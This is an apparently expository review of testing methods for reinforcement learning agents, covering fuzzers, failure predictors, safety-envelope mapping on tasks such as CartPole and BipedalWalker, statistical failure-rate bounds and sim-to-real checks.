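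The table gives the average number of valid crashes and, in brackets, the share of tests that produced one. A "crash" includes failing to reach the goal in time.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,731 (0.9%) | 8,026 (1.8%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.3%) | 11,945 (3.3%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.2%) | 1,000 (1.1%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.5%) | 1,050 (1.0%) | 188 (7.9%) |
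| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.2%) | 97 (1.3%) | 77 (3.8%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.2%) | 7,330 (5.6%) | 195 (9.0%) |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on all three tasks, but its lead over random testing on MountainCar was only 2%. Its tests there were 44% more likely to produce a crash, but random testing ran 40% more tests. Random testing also came second on BipedalWalker, ahead of four purpose-built fuzzers. Many papers leave random testing out of their comparisons, so readers can't tell whether the new method is worth using instead.

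MDPFuzz's lead on CARLA is less certain than it looks from the averages. Its crash count varied so much between runs that a 95% confidence interval for the average goes from about 90 to 490, which includes random testing's 157. MDPFuzz came first in the study's significance tests, but these rank the methods overall, not for each task.

The low counts for CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz are partly due to how readily both discard conditions from their pools. They ran out of conditions within four hours on MountainCar and eight on BipedalWalker. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in every BipedalWalker run, which is the number of starting conditions it was given, so it probably drops a condition after its first crash. He et al. had reported the opposite ranking on BipedalWalker, with 658 crashes for CureFuzz and 126 for MDPFuzz, but they used the original MDPFuzz with its slow familiarity model.

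The best method also depends on how long a test takes. On BipedalWalker, QDFuzz had the highest crash rate per test, but each test took 0.33 seconds, compared with 0.12 for MDPFuzz. If every episode had taken 0.2 seconds longer and the crash rates had stayed the same, QDFuzz would have found more crashes than MDPFuzz in the same 12 hours. On a real robot, where an episode might take a minute, the crash rate per test matters far more than the method's own speed.

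MDPFuzz also found its crashes earliest. Kang and colleagues measured this by the area under the curve of crashes against time, and MDPFuzz's area on BipedalWalker was 43% larger than QDFuzz's. They also counted mutations per crash, which was about one for MDPFuzz on MountainCar and nearly 1,000 for G-Model. Mutations per crash differs from the number of tests run per crash, which was about 76 for MDPFuzz.

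### Many crashes or many kinds of crash

The study counts two crashes as different if either the starting condition or the agent's path differs, so thousands of "unique" crashes may have the same cause. To measure variety, Kang and colleagues grouped similar crashes into clusters, once by test condition and once by the agent's behaviour. On MountainCar there was hardly any difference between the methods. The averages for the other tasks were:

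| Method | BipedalWalker conditions | BipedalWalker behaviours | CARLA conditions | CARLA behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

On CARLA, there is a clear trade-off between the number of crashes found and the variety of behaviour. MDPFuzz found the most crashes but only two kinds of behaviour, while G-Model found about a third fewer crashes but ten kinds. The trade-off doesn't hold on BipedalWalker, where the three methods with the most crashes also found the most kinds of behaviour, although Kang and colleagues treat it as general. Varied conditions also don't guarantee varied failures. SeqDivFuzz's 97 crashes on BipedalWalker came from varied conditions but fell into only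 two behavioural clusters.

The methods rarely found crashes from the same starting conditions, so running two of them for six hours each may reveal more than running one for 12. Kang and colleagues suggest pairing MDPFuzz with QDFuzz.

### Repairing an agent with its crashes

Developers can use the crashes from a search as extra training data. Kang and colleagues tried this only on BipedalWalker. They fine-tuned the agent on 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 from normal episodes, sampling each crash step ten times as often as a normal one. Then they fuzzed the agent for another 12 hours and reran the original 1,000 random tests, 16 of which it had failed before fine-tuning.

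| Source of the crashes | Change in crashes found by the same method | Random tests failed after repair | Failures on tests it used to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −8.1% | 26 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | 13 | 9 |
| CureFuzz | 0.0% | 17 | 13 |
| G-Model | −14.1% | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | 16 | 14 |
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | 19 | 15 |

The repairs mostly replaced old failures with new ones. After the repair with QDFuzz's crashes, for example, the agent passed 12 of the 16 tests it had failed before, but failed 15 that it had passed. None of the changes in the overall failure rate is large enough to rule out chance.

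QDFuzz's apparent lead in repair, at 41.5%, may have more to do with QDFuzz as a test than with the value of its crashes as training data. When the researchers repaired the agent with crashes from random testing, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz or SeqDivFuzz, QDFuzz's count fell by even more, between 51% and 80%. Its count before repair was also only 2,418, compared with 7,330 in the main experiment. The paper doesn't explain this gap, which is far larger than the normal variation between runs.

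Testing a repaired agent with a method that did not supply its training data is more informative, because it can reveal damage that the original fuzzer would miss. For example, random testing found 48% more crashes after repair with CureFuzz's crashes, and MDPFuzz found 31% more after repair with QDFuzz's. Only repair with SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the number of crashes found by each of the six methods, by between 2% and 79.5%.

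### Training a monitor to predict crashes

Crashes can also be used to train a monitor, a separate program that watches the agent and warns of an approaching failure. Kang and colleagues recorded the agent's observations and actions on BipedalWalker over the last 25 steps of each run that crashed and over a random stretch of 25 consecutive steps from each successful run. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of sample apart, using data in which 30% of the samples came from crashes.

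The monitors classified between 93% and 100% of samples correctly, even when the crashes came from a fuzzer that had not supplied the training data. The false alarm rate was usually below 1% and never above 5.2%. These results are good, though a monitor that never gave a warning would be right 70% of the time. The monitor trained on crashes from random testing classified 93.2% of CureFuzz's samples correctly. It gave almost no false alarms, so nearly all its errors were missed crashes, about 22% of the total.

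In use, crashes are much rarer than 30%. Suppose a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.24% checks twelve separate 25-step windows in each 300-step episode. If its errors are independent, it will give a false alarm in about 28 of 1,000 episodes, while an agent that fails 1.6% of the time will crash in 16. The experiment also doesn't measure how early the warning comes. Because the crash samples run up to the fall, the monitor may be detecting a robot that is already falling.

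### Using weaker versions of the agent to find rare failures

If an agent almost never fails, a fuzzer has few failures to guide its search. Uesato et al. studied a simulated humanoid that was trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes and then fell about once every 110,000 episodes. Learning to predict falls from the trained humanoid's failures alone would have taken more episodes than training the humanoid.

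The researchers instead used the training log, because earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often. They trained a neural network on the log to predict failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. To look for a failure in the final agent, they drew 10,000 starting conditions, ran the agent only in the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell.

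Finding a failure with the predictor took a median of 33 episodes across five humanoid agents, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For a driving agent, it took five episodes instead of about 1,000. Including the time to train the predictor, finding a humanoid failure took 76 minutes, compared with 77 hours for random testing. A simpler method, rerunning conditions in which the agent had failed during training, took about 10,000 episodes on the humanoid. For one agent, this method found no failures because the agent had learned to handle every condition on the list.

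The predictor can also help estimate the overall failure rate, which an ordinary search can't do. The remedy is to weight each result. If p(x) is the probability of condition x in normal use, q(x) the probability with which the tester samples it, and c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then over n tests

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of [p(x) / q(x)] × c

Suppose hard conditions make up 1% of normal use, but the tester makes them half of 1,000 tests. Each failure in a hard condition has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. If the agent fails 50 of the 500 hard tests and none of the others, the estimated failure rate in normal use is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1%. On average, this formula gives the true failure rate even if the predictor is poor, as long as the tester has some chance of sampling every condition where the agent can fail.

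Uesato et al. sampled each condition in proportion to p(x) times the square root of its predicted risk, which would minimise the variance of the estimate if the predictions were exact. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 episodes on the humanoid instead of 510,000, and 750 on the driving task instead of 11,000.

The method assumes that the final agent fails in the same kinds of conditions as its predecessors. The predicted probabilities don't have to be accurate. If the predictor overestimates every condition's probability of failure by a factor of 100, it still ranks the conditions correctly and the sampling does not change.

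The assumption fails when the final agent has a weakness that earlier agents didn't have. Early driving agents might crash on sharp bends, for example, while the final one handles bends well but swerves on long straights. The predictor would then select mostly bends for testing. The estimated failure rate would usually be too low but would occasionally jump. In the example above, a single failure in an ordinary condition has a weight of 1.98 and would triple the estimate to about 0.3%.

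As a safeguard, Uesato et al. suggest running random tests in parallel. If the random tests find several failures, the tester uses the random estimate. Otherwise, the tester uses the weighted estimate. At worst, this takes twice as many tests as random testing alone.

### Search with a learned failure predictor

Later methods combine a failure predictor with evolutionary search, which keeps a population of tests, recombines and mutates the best ones, and repeats. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) introduced STARLA, which evolves whole episodes. It favours episodes with low reward, a high predicted chance of failure, and actions the agent was unsure about. It recombines two episodes by cutting them at states to which the agent assigns similar values and swapping the endings. To save simulator time, it runs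 most of the new episodes only at the end of the search.

With the same number of episodes, STARLA found 2,367 failures in CartPole, compared with 1,789 for random testing, and 466 in Mountain Car, compared with 390. But these agents were weak, failing in about 33% of random test episodes in CartPole and 13% in Mountain Car, so the result is weak evidence about agents that rarely fail. When the agent departed from a planned episode, the researchers also replaced what it observed with the planned state. They argue that real sensors are noisy too, but some of these failures might not occur without the replacement.

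A *surrogate model* predicts the outcome of a test so that the tester doesn't have to run it. INDAGO trains a neural network on the agent's training log to estimate the probability of failure, then searches for conditions where that estimate is high. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) extends INDAGO to INDAGO-Nexus, which also rewards conditions that differ from those already selected. INDAGO-Nexus evolves 50 conditions for up to 50 generations using only the surrogate, saves one, and starts again. The simulator runs only the saved conditions.

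Bartlett and colleagues ran INDAGO-Nexus and INDAGO 50 times each on three tasks and counted failures with similar paths as one. INDAGO-Nexus found a median of 5.5 distinct failures in the driving task, compared with 3 for INDAGO, and 7 in the parking task, compared with 5. Both found one on a simulated humanoid. INDAGO-Nexus also reached its first failure sooner, by 67% in driving, 36% on the humanoid and 18% in parking.

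In parking, INDAGO-Nexus found more kinds of failure but fewer failures in total, 10 compared with 14.5. The driving result varied widely between runs. Bartlett and colleagues chose INDAGO's genetic algorithm as the baseline because they considered it INDAGO's strongest version, but *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hill climber as INDAGO's recommended default. The comparison also used one of eight settings that Bartlett and colleagues had tried on the same three tasks, so the gains may be smaller on a new task.

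Xu and colleagues found two problems with tests of earlier surrogates. First, the training log records how the agent performed during training, and the agent may have improved since. When they reran the parking log with the final agent, it passed 71 conditions recorded as failures, more than half of the total. Second, a search that starts from recorded failures can return those same failures as if they were new. Xu and colleagues therefore counted only new failures that they had confirmed with the final agent.

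The surrogate DreamTest learns from every step in the log and predicts how a whole episode would unfold. With the same number of simulator runs, it found more new failures than the best earlier combination of surrogate and search: 29% more in parking, 22% more on a humanoid and 79% more in driving.

### What each method needs, and the problem of new rules

None of these methods needs the agent's source code or network weights. STARLA comes closest, since it uses the values the agent assigns to its possible actions.

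| Method | What the tester needs besides a simulator |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | Pass or fail |
| Hardest conditions first | Pass or fail, and knowledge of what makes the task hard |
| MDPFuzz without its familiarity model | Total reward |
| CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz | The states the agent passes through, and its reward |
| QDFuzz | Reward, and a hand-made description of behaviour |
| G-Model | Examples of normal tests, and the state in which each test ends |
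| STARLA | Training episodes, the agent's action values, and a fixed list of possible actions |
| Uesato et al.'s predictor, INDAGO-Nexus | The conditions and outcomes in the training log |
| DreamTest | Every observation, action and reward in the training log |

Almost all the experiments varied starting states or scenario settings, such as a car's position, the terrain, the traffic or the parked cars, but did not change the rules. Kang and colleagues left out methods that test how agents adapt to new environments, because those methods measure lost performance and recovery instead of crashes.

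A tester can extend random sampling and MDPFuzz to other changes by adding them to the list of settings. For example, pole length can be added as a number and a rule as an on/off switch. But flipping a switch is a large mutation, so the agent's score before the flip is a poor guide to its score afterwards.

Methods based on training logs have a worse problem, because the logs contain only episodes under the original rules. If the developers saved earlier versions of the agent, the tester could run those under the new rules and train a predictor on the results. This would use some of the test budget, but weaker agents fail more often, so they give more information per episode.

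### A procedure for choosing

1. *Count the tests.* Divide the available time by the length of an episode, and set some aside for retesting the worst conditions on fresh seeds. If there are enough tests to try every condition, no search is needed.
2. *Start with random sampling.* A thousand tests will show about 16 failures in an agent that fails 1.6% of the time. If there are none, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. With a slow simulator, even 100 tests are a useful baseline.
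3. *Choose a method for the rest of the budget.* The table matches methods to the situation and the purpose.

| Situation or purpose | Method |
|---|---|
| Episodes take a fraction of a second and random tests find failures | More random tests, and MDPFuzz without its familiarity model |
| Episodes take many seconds and there is no training log | MDPFuzz and QDFuzz, with half the budget each |
| Episodes take many seconds and there is a full training log | DreamTest, or INDAGO-Nexus if the log has only conditions and outcomes |
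| Random tests find no failures and there is a training log | Uesato et al.'s predictor, with random tests in parallel |
| Random tests find no failures and there is no log | Hardest conditions first, then spread out |
| The changes include new rules | Random sampling, then mutation, or a predictor trained on earlier versions run under the new rules |
| An overall failure rate | Random sampling, or weighted sampling if failures are very rare |
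| The most likely failure | Adaptive stress testing, with a realistic model of the disturbances |
| Crashes for repairing the agent | Several methods, with one more held back to test the repair |

4. *Check the search against random sampling.* Halfway through the budget, compare the number of distinct failures per hour. If the search is not ahead, go back to random tests, which at least improve the estimate of the failure rate.

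## Mapping the boundary between safe and failing conditions

A search gives the tester a list of failures, including the most harmful change it found, but an operator usually wants to know whether the agent will work in the conditions at a particular site. Suppose a search finds a pole length and a push force with which a CartPole agent nearly always drops the pole. The agent might fail only in a small region around that point, or in half of all the conditions the tester allowed, and the worst case would look the same. To find out which, the tester has to map the safety envelope by testing across the whole set of conditions and finding where success turns into failure.

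### A CartPole map with two dimensions

The tester first chooses which conditions to use as the dimensions of the map. Good candidates are conditions that vary when the agent is in use, conditions that a search has found harmful, and conditions whose effects might add up because they affect the agent in similar ways. This example uses the length of the pole, normally 1 metre, and the force of a push, normally 10 newtons.

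The next step is to set a performance threshold and a safety limit. Here, an episode succeeds if the agent balances the pole for at least 475 steps and the cart never moves more than 1.5 units from the centre. A condition passes if at least 95% of episodes succeed. Recording dropped poles and safety violations separately also helps, because they need different fixes.

The tester then runs the frozen agent on a coarse grid. The success rates in this table are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

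| Pole length | 5 N | 7.5 N | 10 N | 12.5 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 100% | 99% | 96% | **81%** |
| 1.0 m | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 m | **66%** | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 2.0 m | **8%** | **84%** | 97% | 99% |

The agent fails in four of the 16 conditions, in bold, which lie in two opposite corners.

### Changes that are harmless alone

Many testers vary one setting at a time and keep the others at their normal values. *Learning a subspace of policies for online adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, tested CartPole agents with a longer pole and with a weaker push, but not with both together.

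In the table, this approach covers only the 1-metre row and the 10-newton column. The agent succeeds at least 96% of the time in all seven conditions, so the tester would probably conclude that it can handle any pole from 0.5 to 2 metres and any push from 5 to 12.5 newtons. But with a 2-metre pole and a 5-newton push, the agent succeeds only 8% of the time. If the two changes acted independently, its success rate would be about 97% × 97% = 94%.

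This is because doubling the pole's length halves the effect of a push, and so does halving the force. The agent can cope with either change alone, but not with both, which reduce the effect to a quarter. In the opposite corner, a push has 2.5 times its usual effect and the agent overcorrects.

GS and colleagues found an example of this with their simulated four-legged robot. They disturbed the sensor readings and the actions of an agent trained to limit its safety cost. The table gives the share of episodes that failed in each of nine conditions. As before, a condition passes only if the upper confidence bound on this share is at most 5%.

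| Limit on action disturbance | No sensor disturbance | Sensor limit 0.03 | Sensor limit 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| 0.03 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| 0.06 | 3.5% | **4.6%** | **6.4%** |

The agent passes with either disturbance alone, even at the larger size, but fails when the larger action disturbance is combined with any sensor disturbance. Two disturbances can push the failure rate over the limit simply because their separate effects add up. Alone, the larger action disturbance adds 2.7 percentage points to the failure rate and the larger sensor disturbance adds 2.4. Adding both to the original 0.8% gives 5.9%, which is over the limit.

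Elsewhere, the same paper averages the upper bounds for the nine conditions, gets 3.2%, and marks the whole set as a pass. This is a mistake, because two of the conditions failed. The result also depends heavily on the safety budget. Halving it raises the average bound to 37.6%, so at least four of the nine conditions must fail.

### Refining where neighbours disagree

The 4 × 4 CartPole grid has 24 pairs of neighbouring conditions. In six of these pairs, one condition passes and the other fails, so the boundary runs between them. The tester adds a condition halfway between the two in each of these six pairs. If the agent succeeds in 88% of episodes with a 1.25-metre pole and a 5-newton push, the boundary for that push lies between 1.0 and 1.25 metres. This round adds six conditions, while halving the spacing across the whole grid would add 33. The tester repeats the step until the boundary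 is located precisely enough for the decision at hand.

Refinement can miss an isolated pocket of failure because it adds no tests between two conditions that both pass. If the agent failed only with poles between 1.1 and 1.2 metres, the coarse grid would not reveal it. Some tests should therefore use random conditions in regions that look safe.

Chance can also put the boundary in the wrong place. An agent that succeeds in 194 of 200 episodes has an observed success rate of 97%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 94% to 99%, so its true rate may be below the threshold. It is better to label a condition "pass" if the whole interval is above the threshold, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "undecided" otherwise. Extra episodes then go to the undecided conditions.

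A map also combines many claims, and with 100 conditions a few are likely to be wrong by chance. To account for this, GS and colleagues divide the allowed probability of error equally among the conditions (a Bonferroni correction). The number of episodes needed per condition grows slowly as conditions are added. A single condition needs 45 failure-free episodes, while each of the 16 CartPole conditions needs 99 when they are tested together, and each of 100 conditions would need 135.

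These bounds apply only to the exact lengths and forces tested. To cover the values in between, a tester can draw a random length and force from within each cell for every episode. The bound then applies to the cell's average failure rate, though some parts of the cell may have higher failure rates.

### More than two dimensions

Grids quickly become impractical as dimensions are added, since four values in each of eight dimensions make 65,536 conditions. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) mapped eight dimensions of a pick-and-place task for simulated robot arms, including the object's friction, mass and size and the number of obstacles. The controller followed a fixed script instead of a learned policy, but the mapping works the same way for both.

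Kim began with 20,000 tests, half on each of two robots, using Latin hypercube sampling. This method cuts each range into as many slices as there are tests and uses every slice once, so the tests cover each range evenly. Another 10,000 tests on one robot then concentrated on the ranges where it had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. From the results, Kim fitted a formula for the friction μ\* at which the robot succeeds half the time with an object of mass m, in kilograms:

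μ\*(m) = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

For a 0.5 kg object, the boundary is at a friction of 0.56, and for a 1 kg object it is at 0.82. Above about 1.4 kg, it exceeds 1.2, the highest friction in the test. A single minimum friction would therefore be too strict for light objects or too lax for heavy ones. The underlying risk model is only a rough guide, since it assigns a failed test a higher risk than a successful one 78% of the time.

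Kim's method has the same weakness as one-at-a-time testing because it finds the 30–70% range of each parameter separately, averaging over all the others. In the CartPole table, the average for every pole length is above 70%, so the method would find no boundary range for length in which to run its second batch of tests. Comparing neighbouring conditions avoids this problem.

Another option is to fit a statistical model to the results so far and let it choose the next test. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, did this for simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant. For each untested condition x, their model, a Gaussian process, predicts a safety score μ(x) and its uncertainty σ(x). With h as the passing score, the next test is the condition with the highest value of

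−|μ(x) − h| + βσ(x) + γw(x)

The first term favours conditions near the predicted boundary, and the second favours those the model has little information about. The third favours conditions that are common in use, where w(x) measures how common they are. The constants β and γ set the balance between the three terms.

This took 152 simulator runs per controller, compared with 280 to 320 for methods that don't aim at the boundary. A standard boundary-seeking method needed 185, so most of the saving comes from aiming at the boundary. Jang and colleagues put their model's practical limit at five to ten dimensions.

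### Boundary states in Super Mario Bros.

A tester can also look for the boundary within an episode, at the last moments when the agent can still avoid failure. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues did this for agents playing Super Mario Bros. They called a state *bad* if Mario will lose a life whatever the player does. A *boundary state* is one that isn't bad but where a single action can lead to a bad state.

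Their program finds such states by playing the level itself. It tries actions one after another, and whenever Mario dies it backs up and tries something else, until it reaches the end of the level. The points on the successful route where it had to back up are the boundary states. If the game is random, the program has to repeat each action to see its possible outcomes. To see an outcome of probability p at least once with confidence c, it needs

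log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

repetitions, or 22 for a 10% outcome at 90% confidence.

For each boundary state, the researchers replayed the route up to that point and then let the agent play the next 40 steps. The agent failed the test if Mario died. The program's own route continues safely from every boundary state, which is evidence that each test has an escape.

The team ran every test ten times on agents with different sets of actions. An agent with only two actions, running right and jumping right, failed about 10% of the time, compared with about 38% for the agent with the most actions. By starting the agent slightly before or after a boundary state, the team also found deaths near two boundary states where the original tests had found none.

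These percentages are not death rates in normal play, because an agent may avoid boundary states. The search also finds the boundary of what is possible in the game, not of what the agent can do. An agent that jumps badly may be doomed several steps before it reaches a boundary state.

### The worst case in each region

Some conditions have too many dimensions to map directly. *Quality-diversity search* maps two or three dimensions and searches over the rest, keeping the worst case it finds in each region of the map.

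In the doctoral thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) used it to test TiZero, an agent that had trained for 45 days to play simulated 11-a-side football. The experiment first appeared in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024). Each test starts from given positions for the ball and 20 players, a total of 42 coordinates. The map uses only the ball's two coordinates and divides the field into 160 cells.

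The search repeatedly takes a stored situation, moves the players and the ball by small random amounts, and tests the result. It assigns the new situation to the cell where the ball now lies, and keeps it only if it is worse for TiZero than the one already stored there.

To measure harm, Samvelyan estimated regret with 51 reference policies: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots. Each has its own map of 160 cells. Write V(A, B) for A's average result against B, counting 1 if A scores first, −1 if B does, and 0 if nobody scores within 128 steps. Then

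estimated regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

If a simple bot scores from a position where TiZero, playing against itself, does not, TiZero has missed a chance to score.

The reference policy, though nominally weaker, did better than TiZero in about 90% of the situations that the search stored, and scored in about 70% of them. The search found such situations with the ball anywhere on the field. In some, TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, or shot into its own goal. In another, three of its defenders failed to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball.

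Each cell of this map holds the worst arrangement of players found for that ball position. The map does not show how common such arrangements are, so it is not a safety envelope. In random situations, TiZero was slightly better than the reference policies on average. The search estimated each value from four repetitions and kept the highest, so the values are probably too high and need a retest on fresh seeds. The map is most useful for finding different kinds of weakness. To build a safety envelope, a tester would run random situations in every cell and record the failure rates.

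### What random tests can guarantee

Suppose a tester draws 300 conditions at random, runs one episode in each, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds 0.99%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The calculation doesn't depend on the agent's design or the number of dimensions.

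But the bound holds only for the distribution that the tester drew from. Suppose a CartPole agent always fails with a certain combination of long poles and weak pushes, which makes up 0.5% of the draws. It has a 22% chance of passing all 300 tests, and the claim that it fails less than 1% of the time would be true. Yet a customer whose machine has that combination would see it fail every time. Random tests therefore put no limit on the worst case, because they can miss a small region where the agent always fails.

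The tester can adjust the bound if the conditions in use differ from those in the test by a known amount. If no condition is more than w times as common in use as in the test, then

failure rate in use ≤ w × failure rate in the test

With w = 5, the 1% bound becomes 5%. If some conditions in use never came up in the test, w is infinite and the test no longer gives a bound.

Jang and colleagues measured how much a guarantee weakens when real conditions differ from the stated ones. Their system approves or rejects a controller for a stated mixture of 70% ordinary and 30% stressful conditions. When the real mixture matched, 4.4% of the controllers it approved were unsafe. This rose to 7.2% with a 10% mismatch and 19.4% with a 30% mismatch. Repeatedly recalibrating the system reduced the last figure to 9.2%.

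The tests that refine a boundary can't also serve as the random sample for estimating failure rates, because the tester chose them for being near the boundary. One of Kim's robots succeeded in 33.3% of the evenly spread tests and 63.9% of the boundary tests. Its combined success rate of 48.6% mostly reflects how Kim divided the tests between the two groups. Jang and colleagues use fresh scenarios to estimate failure rates, and a tester mapping a boundary should likewise set aside some episodes for that purpose.

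### Bounds attached to a region

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) try to use the same episodes to bound an agent's probability of a safety violation and to map its safe and failing conditions. They record 1,000 episodes and encode the image of each state with a variational autoencoder. They then draw two regions in the autoencoder's latent space, a strict one and a more generous one around it. The violation probabilities associated with these regions give lower and upper bounds for the agent, with 99.9% confidence.

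The states between the two regions are "tentatively unsafe", and the researchers resumed training from starting points likely to lead to them. The table compares this with the same amount of additional ordinary training.

| Task | Bounds before | After targeted training | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 21–48% | 10–15% | 21–43% |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 11–41% | 9–18% | 20–45% |

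Targeted training narrowed the bounds in both tasks, but the original bounds were very wide. Counting violations in 1,000 independent episodes gives an interval no more than about 10 percentage points wide at the same confidence, so the method is worth the effort only if the tester needs the regions.

The bounds may also be too optimistic. For k violations in N episodes, d adjustable parameters in the region's boundary and an allowed error probability of δ, the paper computes

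ε = [k + d − 1 + √(2(k + d − 1) ln(1/δ))] / N

With two parameters, δ = 0.001 and no violations in 1,000 episodes, the paper's formula gives 0.47%, but the theorem it is derived from gives 0.92%. A tester should use the theorem directly.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions: every starting state is safe, the strict region lies inside the generous one, and the recorded episodes are representative of those in deployment. The last assumption, which the paper calls trivial, is the most likely to fail in a stress test, because a longer pole changes which episodes occur. The assumption about starting states is also a problem, because testers change starting conditions too. Getting bounds for a longer pole requires recording new episodes with that pole.

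### Changes that nobody listed

All these methods need a list of dimensions. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that an open world will always contain changes missing from any such list. They argue that the standard formalism of reinforcement learning leaves out what economists call *Knightian uncertainty*, which is uncertainty that nobody can quantify. Their example is a self-driving car trained only in the United States that then has to drive in the United Kingdom. They point out that evolution, by contrast, has produced species that thrive in places their ancestors never encountered.

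A map is a claim only about a stated set of conditions, which is also the natural reply to Boult and colleagues' objection to generated novelties. The claim is still useful because another tester can check it, and an operator can refuse to run the agent outside the mapped ranges.

However, the reply doesn't help an operator who can't tell when conditions are outside the stated set. Suppose the map for the American car covers rain, road friction and traffic density. On a dry day in London, all three would be within the mapped ranges, but the car would be driving on the wrong side of the road. A monitor that checks only the mapped dimensions would raise no alarm. So the reply works well for a closed setting, such as a factory cell where the operator controls most of what can change, but much less well for a public road.

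Testers can get some evidence about unlisted changes by having another team write novelties in secret, as SAIL-ON did, and testing the agent on them after the map is finished. If the agent fails far more often than expected from the map, the list of dimensions was too short. If it doesn't, that is encouraging, but the second team may have missed some changes too. Lehman and colleagues are right that no amount of testing within a list can give a probability for what lies outside it. Their comparison with evolution is less persuasive as a standard for engineers, because a great many species died out in the process that produced the robust ones.

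### From the simulator to the real system

Almost all maps come from simulators, and a simulator's errors can put the boundary in the wrong place. In the illustrative CartPole table, the agent passes with a 2-metre pole and a 10-newton push. If friction in the real cart takes away 2 newtons, the effective push is 8 newtons, close to a condition where the agent fails. An operator should therefore stay inside the boundary by more than the simulator's likely error.

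Sometimes the gap is too large for a safety margin to cover. Kim trained a robot model from Nvidia, GR00T N1.6, on a standard set of tasks. It succeeded 97.65% of the time on those tasks in one simulator, but failed all 68 industrial scenarios in another. A scripted controller completed all 68, which shows they were possible. The scenarios differed as well as the simulators, so differences in physics may explain only part of the drop. All seven learned models that Kim tested scored zero, possibly because of a fault in how the test connected them to the robot. Kim works for the company behind the test suite and presents the result as a reason to use such suites. Even so, a high score in one simulator can't replace a test in another.

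Jang and colleagues checked their paper-mill simulator against production records they had not used to build it. They recommend first running a controller in "shadow mode", where it receives real data but doesn't control anything. This is safe, but it can't show what would have happened if the plant had followed the controller's commands.

A small number of real trials can still show that a map is wrong. If the map correctly says that an agent fails at most 5% of the time in a condition, four or more failures in 20 trials would happen less than 2% of the time, so that result would be good reason to reject the map there. Twenty trials without a failure are much weaker evidence that the map is right, because they give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 14%. It makes sense to run these trials in conditions that the operator expects to use and that lie close to the mapped boundary,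 where an error in the simulator is most likely to turn a pass into a failure.

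## Comparing agents under the same changes

A map shows where one agent works, but an operator often has several agents to choose from, and a developer wants to know whether a new version is more robust than the old one. When agents are compared, their ranking can depend as much on which changes are tested as on the agents themselves.

### One shared set, or a separate search for each agent

A tester can run every agent on the same fixed list of novelties or search for each agent's worst case. The two designs can rank the same agents in opposite orders. The success rates in this table are illustrative.

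| Change to CartPole | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Longer pole | 98% | 85% |
| Weaker push | 97% | 84% |
| Stronger gravity | 96% | 83% |
| Steady wind | 45% | 80% |
| *Average* | 84% | 83% |
| *Worst* | 45% | 80% |

A does slightly better than B on average, but B's worst case is far better. An operator would choose A for indoor work and B if wind is possible.

When every agent faces the same set of changes, the tester can also use the same random seeds for all of them and compare the scores pair by pair. But the set may not include any agent's worst case. If the tester had left out wind, A would have looked better in every condition.

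A separate search for each agent's worst case can reveal a weakness to wind, but the results are harder to compare. The lowest score a search finds is only an upper limit on the agent's true minimum. If the searches return 45% for agent A and 80% for agent B, B's true minimum could still be 10%, in a condition that the search missed. Ranking B above A therefore assumes that the search worked equally well on both.

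In either design, the tester should report scores as well as negative impact, because an agent that scores zero in every environment has a negative impact of zero under every change.

### Why one agent's failures make a biased test

Suppose a tester fuzzes agent A, collects 100 conditions in which it fails, and then runs agent B on them. A scores zero because the tester kept only conditions in which A fails. If A fails in 10% of all conditions, B fails in 20%, and their failures are unrelated, B will pass about 80 of the 100 tests. B looks far better even though it fails twice as often overall. If the tester had instead fuzzed B and collected 100 of its failures, A would have passed about 90 tests and B none.

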